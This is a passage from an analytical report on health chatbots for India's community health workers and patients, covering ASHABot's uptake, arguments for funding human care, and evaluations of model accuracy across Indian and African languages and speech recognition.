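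ANMs got nothing for the extra work and thought some questions were too basic to ask. They were also afraid of blame. One worried that everyone would learn she didn't know something simple, and most ANMs ignored such questions rather than admit they didn't know the answer. Others would not answer vague questions. An ASHA might ask for a dose without saying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and the ANM could not ask her through the bot. A few felt safer because the bot combined their answers with other people's. The rest were reluctant to answer because they would be held responsible for what they said. This is a problem for anyone who supports the arrangement because it keeps a person responsible.

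### Where ASHABot stands now

ASHABot has grown well beyond the 869 ASHAs Microsoft counted in June 2025. Khushi Baby's *An integrated public health platform* reports that 7,800 ASHAs asked it 70,000 questions during 2025, or about nine each. ASHAs in Salumbar sent an average of 88 messages each in three and a half months, while a field worker phoned regularly to encourage them. Microsoft says the long-term goal is to reach every ASHA in the country, and 7,800 is less than 1% of them.

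Some ASHAs the bot reached have stopped using it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) met 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan, where the bot is called ASHA Saheli ("ASHA's friend"). Nineteen had heard of it, but none had used it in the past month. Several confused it with other apps. One blamed her workload, and another said that ASHAs couldn't afford to use WhatsApp for this. Twenty women are too few to represent all 7,800, but the researchers include staff of Khushi Baby and Microsoft, who had no reason to make the bot look unpopular.

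### Using the model to train health workers

Sehgal and colleagues had gone to Rajasthan mainly to study another use of the model, helping ASHAs practise difficult conversations without answering medical questions. They first wanted to know how ASHAs currently handle such conversations. A member of the partner nonprofit handed each ASHA a phone and said that a woman needed advice. The caller was an actor with a script. In one version she had a nine-month-old daughter, relatives who resisted contraception, and worries about Antara, a three-month contraceptive injection. In the other she had four daughters and a family that wanted a son. The researchers asked for consent straight after the call and deleted the recording if the ASHA refused.

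Most of the ASHAs gave health information when the caller's problem was her family. One caller asked how to convince her husband and mother-in-law. The ASHA said "we will explain" several times, never said what the explanation would be, and asked whether there was any other problem. In 15 of the 20 calls, the caller was left to deal with the problem herself, with no definite offer of help.

ASHABot could have helped with some of what went wrong. The ASHAs' estimates of how long a woman must rest after sterilisation ran from 8 days to two months, and one ASHA forgot the details of a pill she had just recommended. But another told the caller twice that a new pregnancy so soon would do no harm, then explained the risks correctly in her interview. She already knew the facts, so a chatbot that supplied them might have made no difference.

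After the call and the interview, each ASHA tried a chatbot in which GPT-4o played a Hindi-speaking village woman. Network trouble disrupted four sessions. Of the 16 ASHAs who finished, 14 said the woman seemed realistic or the chatbot was easy to use. They tried it only once, with researchers in the room, so nobody knows whether practice would improve their counselling.

Two of them wanted to play the chatbot's voice to stubborn relatives, and two others wanted to ask it medical questions. Sehgal and colleagues would use it only for rehearsal. Its feedback would describe the exchange without marking the ASHA's reply right or wrong. For example, it would point out that the woman had mentioned her mother-in-law and the ASHA had answered with pregnancy risks. A mistake by the model matters less in rehearsal because no patient acts on it.

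Their study also casts doubt on one of ASHABot's success stories. An ASHA in Salumbar showed two hesitant women the bot's answer that Antara does not cause infertility, and both came for the injection the next morning. Correcting this false belief was a benefit, but Sehgal and colleagues argue that a woman's agreement doesn't prove the counselling was good, since she may have sound reasons to refuse or wait. They also note that ASHAs are paid for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up. The worker who passes on the model's answer may therefore have a financial interest in how the patient responds.

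### Objections from workload and reach

ASHAs may have no time for another tool. Rohini Pawar, an ASHA in Maharashtra, uses seven apps, keeps paper registers of the same information and sometimes works until midnight to finish both, according to New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front-Line Women*. A delegation of ASHAs that visited the National Health Mission in Delhi in 2025 found that senior officials thought the job took four hours a day. One delegate said most ASHAs work at least six to eight.

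ASHAs' pay is low and irregular. They get a stipend of nearly $40 a month plus a payment for each task, which on average comes to between $55 and $165 if the money arrives on time. A cheap smartphone costs $135 to $170, and most states don't provide one. One ASHA in Odisha uses three or four times as much mobile data as her $1.15 monthly allowance covers. In Salumbar, Khushi Baby had supplied the phones and paid for the data, so ASHAs elsewhere would probably use the bot less.

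ASHAs also have reason to distrust official software. New Lines Magazine reports that in 2021 more than 20,000 of them in Haryana refused to use government phones until the state removed an app that tracked their movements.

Supporters reply that ASHABot needs no new app and saves a worker from waiting for her weekly meeting with the ANM. Khushi Baby is also trying to reduce paperwork with a separate record system, which it credits with removing more than 180 redundant indicators across 12 national health programmes. These are good points, but ASHAs in Salumbar sent 37 per cent of their messages between 5 and 9 in the morning, when many were preparing for work. That may be convenient, but it also adds to their unpaid time. If the bot saved them much work overall, it is hard to see why none of the 20 women Sehgal and colleagues met had used it in a month.

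A service that works through ASHAs also reaches only the people and problems that ASHAs deal with. In Salumbar, an ASHA visits about ten households a day. If her 1,000 people live in some 200 households, she needs about 20 working days to visit each household once. Much of her work concerns mothers and children, so a man with chest pain at midnight is unlikely to call her. But she can bring the model's answers to women who have no phone. ASHAs also share answers with each other. One played a reply about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues.

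People with phones can bypass the health worker, and some Indian services now invite them to. ARMMAN, which gives ANMs a chatbot for managing high-risk pregnancies, also runs a WhatsApp channel for pregnant women and mothers with more than 330,000 subscribers. In one quarter, over 13,500 of these women sent it nearly 24,000 messages, some about pain in the ninth month, according to ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026). The Madhya Pradesh government has launched a chatbot that pregnant women use directly, and officials chose WhatsApp so that the women wouldn't need a separate app, according to Lokmat Times' *MP launches AI chatbot 'SUMAN SAKHI' to empower women's health access*.

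In a project in Dewas, in the same state, the AI checks on pregnant women before a health worker visits, which reverses the usual order. It asks how they are, whether they have had their tests and whether they are ready for the birth. Nai Dunia's *एआई पूछेगा मां और बच्चे की सेहत का हाल* (2026) reports that it raises an alert at any sign of danger. If the woman can't get to a clinic by herself, someone still has to go to her house, and in most villages that will be an ASHA or an ANM.

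## The case for investing in human care first

When the chatbot in Dewas flags a pregnant woman as in danger, a clinic needs staff and drugs to treat her. Many Indian public health researchers and doctors would fund staff and drugs before chatbots. Some would also restrict what chatbots may tell patients, or keep chatbots from certain tasks until they prove safe.

### Who makes the case

In its chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Digital Technologies, and Health* (2025), the People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, warns of an "exaggerated technologic euphoria" that leaves the structural problems of health systems unaddressed. Devaki Nambiar, a member of the movement's Indian branch, sat on the editorial committee. The movement accepts that AI could spread medical knowledge where resources are scarce, provided that governments regulate and steer it.

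*Artificial intelligence in health care* (KV, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises a national conference on the subject that the *Indian Journal of Medical Ethics* helped to organise in spring 2025. Anita Gurumurthy, who runs the Bengaluru nonprofit IT for Change, said India invests too little in public health. She doubted that such a fragile system could adopt advanced technology without worsening inequality. Anant Phadke, a veteran campaigner on access to medicines, wanted health care to remain a public good. George (2026) dissents in the same journal, arguing in *Responsible Health-AI* that medical ethics cannot resist the logic of the AI age and can only reassess the new dilemmas from within it.

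Amit Sethi, an engineer, and Swapnil Rane, a pathologist, both build medical AI and hold a view similar to Gurumurthy's. In The Week's *Why AI alone won’t heal Indian’s healthcare* (2025), they write that "health care is not a market commodity". They want the government to choose which problems AI is used to address, and doctors to stay in charge of its use.

Professional bodies and individual doctors mostly ask for narrower measures. *Don't Blindly Trust AI for Medicine Prescriptions* (Farhat, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Pharmacy Council of India warned against choosing medicines on an AI's suggestion and called for strict government action. In ANI's *Do not use AI for self-diagnosis* (2026), Uma Kumar, head of rheumatology at the public hospital AIIMS in Delhi, described a patient who used ChatGPT to diagnose his back pain, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and suffered bleeding.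 Another doctor, Gilada, told Firstpost that chatbots should not diagnose users but tell them to see a doctor. That would help someone like Kumar's patient, who could get to a leading hospital, but it offers little to a person with no doctor to see.

*Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart et al., 2026), a viewpoint on ChatGPT's health feature in the United States, separates two kinds of reform. "Upstream" reforms improve access to care through universal coverage, mobile clinics, rural training for medical students and a public say in how the health system runs. "Downstream" safeguards apply to the chatbot. Developers would connect it to human services, auditors would test its triage, and nobody would use it for triage until it was accurate enough. Evaluators would judge it by whether fewer people went without care, not by how much people used it. Barnhart et al. want both kinds of reform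 because safeguards alone could produce a very safe chatbot whose users still had no clinic. The distinction applies equally well to India, although many of the American problems they describe, such as expiring insurance subsidies, do not.

Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* makes a milder case. It responds to excitement over a study in Nairobi clinics in which clinicians who had an AI tool made fewer errors. It accepts that AI could improve primary care in Africa, but warns against "a premature celebration". The warning applies more strongly to chatbots for patients, because the Nairobi tool advised clinicians who had the patient in front of them.

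### Advice that people can't act on

Some breast and lung cancers respond to drugs that target a particular protein or mutation, but only about a third of the Indian patients who might benefit are tested for it, according to Sethi and Rane. They also report that India has barely a fifth of the radiologists and pathologists it needs. A chatbot could tell these patients to ask for the test, but it couldn't supply the pathologist or pay for the test. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (2026) points out that automated diagnosis can't settle whether a treatment is affordable either.

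In *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, Kudymowa, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, makes the argument for poorer countries in general. She compares the usual bottlenecks in their health systems with what AI could plausibly do about them in the next two to five years. She expects AI to help most with missing information, poor coordination and paperwork, and least with shortages of staff, buildings or money. AI can improve the care that existing staff give by saving clinicians' time and supporting their decisions. It can't do the hands-on work, so she expects the large staffing gaps to remain. She calls her quick review of recent literature shallow, and it contains no new measurements.

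She also warns that easier access to advice can raise demand faster than clinics can expand. Suppose a clinic can see 40 patients a day and 35 come. If a chatbot persuades 15 more people to go, the clinic has to turn away 10 of the 50, and some of those 10 may be sicker than people it treated. But if the chatbot also tells 10 of the original 35, correctly, that they can recover at home, 40 people arrive and the clinic can see them all. A chatbot that sends nearly everyone to a doctor as a precaution would therefore do the most harm where clinics are already full.

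In India this argument is strongest for specialist care, where the public sector's shortage is worst. If a chatbot tells a woman to see a gynaecologist, she may find that the nearest post is vacant. People can more often follow advice to see a general doctor.

Supporters of open access reply that people often do lack information. The woman who asked about calcium and iron already had both tablets. The actors whom Das and colleagues sent to clinics in rural Madhya Pradesh all saw a provider but usually didn't get the correct treatment. A chatbot might have warned them, though they would still have needed a better clinic to go to.

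Researchers could settle this dispute one illness at a time by following people whom a chatbot told to get a particular test, counting how many got it within a month, and asking the others what stopped them.

### Whether chatbots let governments put off hiring

Ministers may feel less pressure to provide doctors if they can point to a chatbot. Barnhart fears that this "political complacency" will delay investment in clinics and staff, though he lists it among the risks that nobody has fully established yet. In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* observed that weak public health infrastructure was making AI more appealing in countries such as India, while rules for AI remained underdeveloped.

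NDTV's *AI In Healthcare* reports an official statement in which the government now presents AI as a way to help fill gaps left by specialist shortages. The health secretary, Punya Salila Srivastava, says the aim is to reduce the burden on medical staff, not to replace doctors, according to *AI to Ease Healthcare Burden, Not Replace Doctors*.

National figures show no sign so far that AI has displaced spending on human care. PIB's *India's Health Transformation* (2026), a government publication, reports that the number of medical colleges more than doubled in 12 years and that the government has brought over 186,000 primary care centres into operation. Many of those centres are probably upgrades of existing facilities, since India already had about 200,000 sub-centres and primary health centres in 2023. Most of the 12 years also passed before useful chatbots were available to the public,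 so that period is a poor guide to what ministers will do now.

Supporters of chatbots answer that the money involved is too small to matter. Kudymowa notes that the cost of running a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell by more than 99 per cent between late 2022 and late 2024. This reply is persuasive for a single chatbot but weaker for AI policy as a whole. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, has a budget of about Rs 104 billion, according to the Gates Foundation's *Building Intelligence into India's Healthcare Story*. That is only 2.5 per cent of the Rs 4.14 trillion of health spending reported for 2023–24. But if a rural doctor costs Rs 1.2 million a year (an assumed figure), filling all 9,354 vacant doctors' posts at rural primary health centres would cost about Rs 11 billion a year, which the mission's budget would cover for nine years. The mission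 serves every sector, so health chatbots can account for only part of the money.

Those posts may not be empty for lack of money, since a state has already created each of them. A government that wanted to save money could more easily do so by not creating them. In *India's healthcare paradox*, Malhotra (2026) regards the vacancies as a threat to universal health coverage and recommends better working conditions and lasting incentives.

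One way to test this argument is to compare states. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that filling vacancies is primarily the states' job, and states have adopted chatbots at different times. Researchers could check whether health budgets and new posts grow more slowly after a state launches a patient chatbot, as Madhya Pradesh has, than in similar states without one.

Health systems choosing between chatbots and human care should count staff time as well as money. Sreerupa, a researcher at the Institute of Social Studies Trust in Delhi, told a 2025 conference that ASHAs (India's community health workers) face pressure to become digitally skilled "smart ASHAs" for no extra pay, and that part of the new work is collecting data. Sethi and Rane want hospitals to free senior doctors from some clinical duties to lead AI projects, which would leave those doctors less time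 for patients.

The more serious reply is that postponing chatbots also costs lives. India has added many places for medical students, but the full supply of new doctors will take about a decade to arrive, according to ThePrint. Whether a chatbot is worth having in the meantime depends on how long it delays better care. Suppose a village would get good human care in *T* years, worth *d* a year, and that a chatbot worth *c* a year could serve it until then. If the chatbot makes the government *k* years late, the village gains *c*(*T* + *k*) from the chatbot and loses *dk* of human care. It comes out ahead only if

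*k* < *cT*/(*d* − *c*)

With a wait of ten years and human care worth five times as much as the chatbot, the break-even delay is 2.5 years. If human care is worth ten times as much, it is just over one year. These values are guesses, but if they are right, a fairly short delay would cancel out a decade of benefit from the chatbot.

The wait for human care may also be shorter than ten years, because doctors can treat some village patients remotely. The government counts more than 470 million telemedicine consultations so far.

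### A chatbot for the poor and a doctor for the rich

Barnhart expects that some people will have clinicians who use AI while others have only the AI. He uses the term "solidarity gap" for the difference between the ideal of shared responsibility for health care and the uneven support people get. At the 2025 conference, Indranil, a professor of public policy at O P Jindal Global University, made a related argument about "elite capture", in which powerful groups take the benefits of a technology and exclude everyone else.

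The two tiers may already be forming. Dash (2026), in *From ChatGPT diagnosis to ‘dhuk dhuk’*, reports that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, complained in August 2026 about people diagnosing themselves with ChatGPT before they see a doctor. The patients he described had a doctor as well as ChatGPT, while a villager who asks the same question may have only ChatGPT.

But care in India was unequal long before chatbots arrived. In many villages the usual alternative is an informal provider, so someone who consults a chatbot instead isn't giving up a doctor. IDR describes chatbots as filling gaps for women who would otherwise have no access or information. If a government withheld the chatbot for the sake of equality, these women would be worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

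Critics can answer that they object to the inequality becoming permanent, which would happen if the chatbot reduced the pressure to provide doctors. The comparison between states would test whether it does, but part of the argument rests on values. In *Beyond the algorithm*, a letter in the *Indian Journal of Medical Ethics*, Ravikumar (2025) worries about losing the human connection in care. Someone who believes that society owes every sick person the attention of another human being will object to chatbot-only care even if the chatbot gives better answers. No trial could refute that belief, but patients in Bihar might not share it, and researchers could ask them.

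### Who answers for harm, and who gains

A family can complain to a medical council about a doctor who harmed a patient. If a general chatbot's advice caused the harm, the family may have to pursue a foreign company, and Indian law on such cases is unsettled. Most speakers at the 2025 conference opposed giving AI the final decision, however well it had been tested, because it can't be held to account.

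Critics add that companies gain data and customers whether or not patients get better. Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, told the conference that insurers and drug companies use health data linked to digital identities to target particular groups. The People's Health Movement describes governments becoming clients of large technology companies. Brazil, for instance, keeps its national health data network on Amazon's servers, and Denmark became locked in to private suppliers when it digitalised social care. These examples of records and infrastructure show how dependence can arise, but not that a chatbot company has misused what Indian patients type.

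Supporters of open access reply that the alternatives are often no more accountable. An informal provider answers to no medical council and may keep no notes, whereas a chatbot company has a record of the conversation and enough money to pay damages. People will also keep using general chatbots whatever governments decide about official ones. In The Week's *From diagnostics to policy* (2026), a doctor named Mukherjee says scarce appointments push people to treat themselves and will do so until the health system improves. If a state blocked a chatbot such as ARMMAN's, some of the chatbot's users would probably turn to ChatGPT, which Indian institutions have much less control over.

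This is a good argument against postponing purpose-built services, but it doesn't justify leaving companies unaccountable, since a government can make a company liable without banning its product. Contracts and audits could establish who holds the data and what they do with it, but how much accountability to give up for wider access is a question of values. Barnhart proposes bodies to support people harmed by the use of their data, and a levy on companies that profit from health data. The levy would help pay for ordinary clinics, so companies that gained from the shortage of care would have to help reduce it.

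## How good the answers are in local languages and conditions

The three positions rest partly on different guesses about how good a chatbot's answers are. Khosla thinks a model can already do nearly everything a doctor does by talking, while many who disagree with him expect chatbots to give invented facts to patients who can't recognise them. The evidence favours Khosla when the questions are complete and written in English. But many Indians write to a health service in Hindi, Telugu or a mixture of languages, and they often leave out relevant facts. They also need advice that suits their family circumstances and the medicines and food available to them.

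### Why quality falls outside English

Developers train models on far more text in English than in Hindi, and on far more in Hindi than in Santali, a language of eastern India. Much medical knowledge carries over between languages, because a model represents the same idea in similar ways in each. Everyday names for illnesses carry over less well. Many Indian women call vaginal discharge *safed paani*, or "white water". *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026), by Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, includes a question from a Kannada speaker who calls diabetes "sugar disease". A strong model will probably recognise both names, but India has many more like them, and some rarely appear in writing.

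The same content also takes more tokens in some languages. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues found in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) that an average answer took 905 tokens in English and 1,173 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, although the word counts were similar. Extra tokens make an answer slower and more expensive. If the developer limits the tokens in a reply, an answer that reaches the limit is also cut off after fewer words. Older models also need extra tokens for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, Marathi and Nepali.

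Code-mixing, or switching between languages or scripts within a message, adds to the difficulty. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages that mothers and carers had sent to a large Indian maternal health nonprofit. About four in five of the Hindi messages and nearly three in four of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, in which neither language has a standard spelling.

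### One message, step by step

One of these users wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which means roughly "in the eighth month, what should one do and not do?"

The model first splits the message into tokens. The Hindi verb for "do" has one spelling in Devanagari, but in Latin letters people write *karna*, *krna* or *karnaa*. The model splits each of these spellings into different tokens, some of them rare in its training text.

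The model then has to work out what the message means. The word *ni* is short for *nahin*, "not". If the model misses it, the user seems to ask the same thing twice and may get no warning about what to avoid. The message also doesn't mention a pregnancy, so on a service for mothers, "8 month" could refer to a baby, who needs different advice.

Many services then sort messages by urgency. Khullar and colleagues had models label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. GPT-4o labelled this message too vague, even though its explanation described a general inquiry with no symptoms. When another user asked much the same thing in Marathi, written in Devanagari, GPT-4o correctly labelled it as not an emergency.

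If the service uses retrieval, the software must next find a suitable passage. A keyword search for *krna* will find nothing in a government guideline. A search by meaning does better but may return advice on feeding an eight-month-old. Finally, the model has to choose a language and script for the reply, and may pick English or a formal Hindi that the user reads slowly.

Across all the messages, the five strongest models scored on average between 1 and 8 points out of 100 lower in Latin script than in native script. The scores are F1, which combines how many cases of each kind a model finds with how often its labels are right. In Nepali the gap reached 24 points. Most of the extra mistakes resembled the one above. The best models called 25 per cent of harmless Latin-script messages too vague, compared with 13 per cent of those in native script. They were less likely to dismiss an emergency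 as harmless in Latin script (15 per cent) than in native script (21 per cent). If a service responded to vague messages with a question, many of these mistakes would cause only a short delay.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the difference between scripts could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this nonprofit, multiplying its 41 million users by the 56 per cent of messages in Latin script and an average loss of 8.6 per cent. The calculation treats a fall in score as a count of errors and assumes one message per user. It also includes many errors that would harm nobody.

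More worryingly, the best models recognised only about two thirds of the emergencies in every script, and in English too. The models were instructed to treat any localised pain or dizziness as an emergency, so some of the cases they missed were probably aches that a doctor wouldn't consider urgent, but others may have been serious.

The remedy depends on the language. Better triage instructions might prevent most of the Latin-script errors in Hindi, because the model made them after it had understood the message. In Telugu and Kannada, most of the errors came from failing to understand the message. GPT-4o missed more emergencies when it was told to rewrite every message in native script and reason about it. When it did this only for messages it had first called too vague, it caught 69 per cent of Latin-script emergencies, up from 64 per cent.

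### Spoken questions

A voice note has to pass through speech recognition before any of these steps. Researchers measure the damage as a word error rate,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added and *N* the number the speaker said. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *SraVaani 1.0*, compared four systems, including one of their own. The table gives errors per 100 words for some of the languages.

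| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Marathi | 21.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| Telugu | 28.9 | 28.7 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| Kannada | 32.9 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 45.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 34.8 |
| Maithili | 50.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 27.5 |
| Santali | 72.0 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 57.3 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the recordings differ between languages and Santali had only about seven minutes of them. SraVaani also has an advantage, because its training and test recordings come from the same collections. Even so, Gemini got about half the words wrong in Bhojpuri, Maithili and Magahi, all spoken in Bihar. Open access is meant above all for places like rural Bihar, where a voice note could be close to unusable unless the speaker switched to Hindi.

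Speech recognition makes more errors when speakers are ill or the room is noisy. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight systems on 162 interviews from an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital, which staff had recorded on phones in busy wards. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made 14 errors per 100 words in English, 19 in Hindi and 35 in Kannada. Whisper, a widely used open system, made 47, 72 and 99. Sarvam's system did worse on patients than on doctors, and worse on patients without a degree than on those with one. Psychiatric patients may speak unusually slowly or incoherently, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary question about a cough.

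A word error rate counts every word equally, although losing "not" matters much more than losing "please". A model can also correct some errors from context, as ASHABot did when its speech recognition software transcribed "breath" as "mother-in-law". This works when one word in seven is wrong, but when half are wrong, the model has little context left.

### Models against clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya

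The Rwandan study provides some of the strongest evidence in favour of chatbots. Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda. The workers sent in 7,143 questions. Nurses rejected 1,534 as incomplete, inaudible or badly structured, leaving 5,609. Of these, 1,133 were about malaria and 802 were about mothers and newborns. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, as did five models: Gemini-2, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, an open model built for medicine.

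Experts then rated a random 524 of the question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including risk of bias, omission of important information and understanding of local context. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the raters couldn't agree. Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average, and its lead on individual measures ranged from 0.38 to 1.10. All five models scored higher than the clinicians in English, and each of their answers cost a tiny fraction of what a clinician's did.

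The raters judged 108 of the 524 questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's Kinyarwanda output was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, which is less than a fifth of Gemini-2's lead over the doctors. This difference is approximate because the English and Kinyarwanda ratings covered different questions.

Raters appeared to favour the models' longer and more orderly answers. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. But a short answer such as "refer her today" may tell the health worker all she needs. Length can't explain the whole gap between the doctors and the models, because Gemini-2 led on every measure, including leaving out irrelevant material. A fairer comparison would give the doctors and the models the same word limit.

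The questions were also easier to answer than those in real conversation. Health workers had spent a day learning to describe the patient, the background, their own assessment and what they had done, and linguists corrected the transcripts before the models received them. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, but the workers had already supplied most of what a clinician would ask about. The Rwandan nurses would not have accepted a question like the one from the ASHA in Salumbar, who asked for a dose without saying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn. For India, the study therefore suggests that a model can answer a well-prepared question from a health worker at least as well as a general practitioner can in writing. It is weaker evidence about how well a model would answer a patient who typed a few words herself.

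*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in Kenya. The study compared GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, MedGemma and o3 with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers without knowing where each came from.

| Measure (5 is best) | Doctors | Range of the five models |
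|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omitting nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limiting the severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Leaving out irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

Just over half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. They wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each case, whereas the models had instructions to answer as a professor of primary health care and use Kenyan guidelines. The doctors are still a reasonable comparison for India, where recent graduates staff many primary health centres. But every answer was in English, so the study doesn't show how well the models work in local languages. It also isn't fully independent confirmation, because PATH staff and several other researchers worked on both studies.

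Average scores can also hide rare dangerous answers, and the 105 Kinyarwanda questions that remained in the Rwandan study are too few to rule out such answers.

### Tests in India and Nepal

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, built an assistant for a WhatsApp service whose users write in English, Hindi or Assamese. It runs on GPT-4 Turbo and doesn't diagnose or prescribe. Software first looks for signs that the message concerns a pregnancy, the weeks after a birth or a newborn, because a fever of 102°F calls for same-day care in a pregnant woman but is an emergency in a newborn. Urgent messages get a fixed reply that experts wrote. For other messages, the software searches documents on maternal health in India by keyword and by meaning, and the model bases its answer on the results.

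The team tested the parts separately before launch. Experts made up 150 cases, 90 of them urgent. The assistant caught 43 of the 45 immediate emergencies but only 35 of the 45 cases that needed care the same day, and it raised 9 false alarms among the 60 non-urgent cases. On 781 questions from real users, it used a fixed reply 17 times, and experts agreed with 15 of those. One of the two mistakes was a refusal to answer a vague message about pain that might have been a crisis. The experts checked only the messages that triggered a fixed reply, so this test couldn't reveal emergencies the assistant had missed altogether.

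Three medical professionals also rated 59 ordinary answers. They found serious errors in two and serious danger in none, though with so few answers the true rate of dangerous ones could be as high as 6 per cent. Both errors followed messages that left out information. In one, the model assumed a stage of pregnancy that the woman hadn't mentioned and reassured her on that basis. The tests also showed that the fixed replies existed only in English, so a woman who reported an emergency in Hindi would have got her most important message in English. The team concluded that it needed versions in each language, and its partners have since started a pilot.

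Doctors can judge whether an answer is correct, but they are less able to judge whether a Malayalam speaker would find it clear and useful. Hamna and colleagues therefore developed a test called Samiksha. Five Indian health organisations, including ARMMAN and Khushi Baby, helped choose its subjects and criteria. Fifteen native speakers wrote 810 questions, split equally between Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Twenty-three native speakers then rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy. Overall, they preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, followed by Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, and then Meta's Llama 3.1.

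Hamna and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the answers. It gave nearly all of them close to full marks and preferred Sarvam-M. Its scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (about 0.13, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People marked answers down for missing information and clumsy language, but GPT-4o did not. This is a problem for developers because they can't afford to have people check thousands of answers in every language. The human ratings have limits too, because the raters weren't clinicians and found accuracy hard to judge. All the question writers used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school.

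The organisations wanted replies to start by asking for any missing details. Samiksha allows only one reply to each question, so it can't show which models do this well.

The largest of the South Asian tests produced the worst results. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, recruited about 9,000 people across Nepal, mostly through workshops, to question a chatbot about subjects such as menstruation, sex and contraception. Specialists who assessed the answers to 14,132 questions rated 62 per cent as accurate but only 35 per cent as "proper", meaning accurate, complete, in the right language and free of other faults. They considered 98 answers (less than 1 per cent) unsafe.

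These results are a poor guide to current chatbots. The workshops took place between October 2023 and February 2024, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 with a token limit that cut off 65 per cent of its answers in mid-sentence, so many were bound to look incomplete. The published percentages are also inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues report that 74 per cent of answers lacked necessary information, but if 35 per cent were proper, the figure can't exceed 65 per cent.

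On 100 of the questions, GPT-4 was accurate 50 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had scored 62 per cent on the full set, so these 100 were either much harder or marked more strictly. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were Latin-script Nepali replies to Latin-script questions. It did better when it answered Latin-script questions in Devanagari.

### Languages tested and newer models

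India's constitution recognises 22 scheduled languages. The Indian and Nepali studies above, together with three others, cover ten of them.

| Health questions tested | Scheduled languages |
|---|---|
| Questions that speakers wrote | Assamese, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Punjabi, Telugu |
| Only translated or standard test questions | Bengali, Tamil |
| None in these studies | Bodo, Dogri, Gujarati, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Odia, Sanskrit, Santali, Sindhi, Urdu |

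*CLINIC* (2025), a test of how trustworthy models are on health, includes Bengali. *ArogyaSutra* (2026) covers Bengali and Tamil, but Gemini 2.5 Pro translated its questions from English, and translated questions are usually tidier than real ones. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini answered pregnancy questions in Telugu better than GPT-4o or Perplexity. The absence of Gujarati, Odia and Urdu leaves a large gap, since each has tens of millions of speakers.

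The models in these health studies are mostly one or two generations old. More recent tests in Indian languages cover other subjects, but they give some idea of what has changed. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which measures how reliably models follow instructions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.3 in English and averaged 90.0 across 14 Indian languages. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a question into a database query. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6.5 points lower in five Indian languages than in English, and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B scored 18.6 points lower. For three of the four models in that comparison, scores fell less in Hinglish than in the Indian languages, perhaps because Hinglish keeps many English nouns.

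*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (October 2026) found that all ten models it compared still did better in English, though the gap was much smaller for the strongest models. On mathematics problems, the best models' scores varied by only about three points across 12 Indian languages. Newer models also handle mixed language more naturally. In *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote Hindi consultations with English words such as "fever" where Indian doctors use them.

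A current leading model would therefore probably answer a clear, typed question in a major Indian language only slightly worse than the same question in English. This is less certain for voice notes in Maithili or for Kannada typed in Latin script. Testing current models on the old Nepali and WhatsApp questions could settle much of this, though specialists would still have to mark the answers.

### Fit with local conditions

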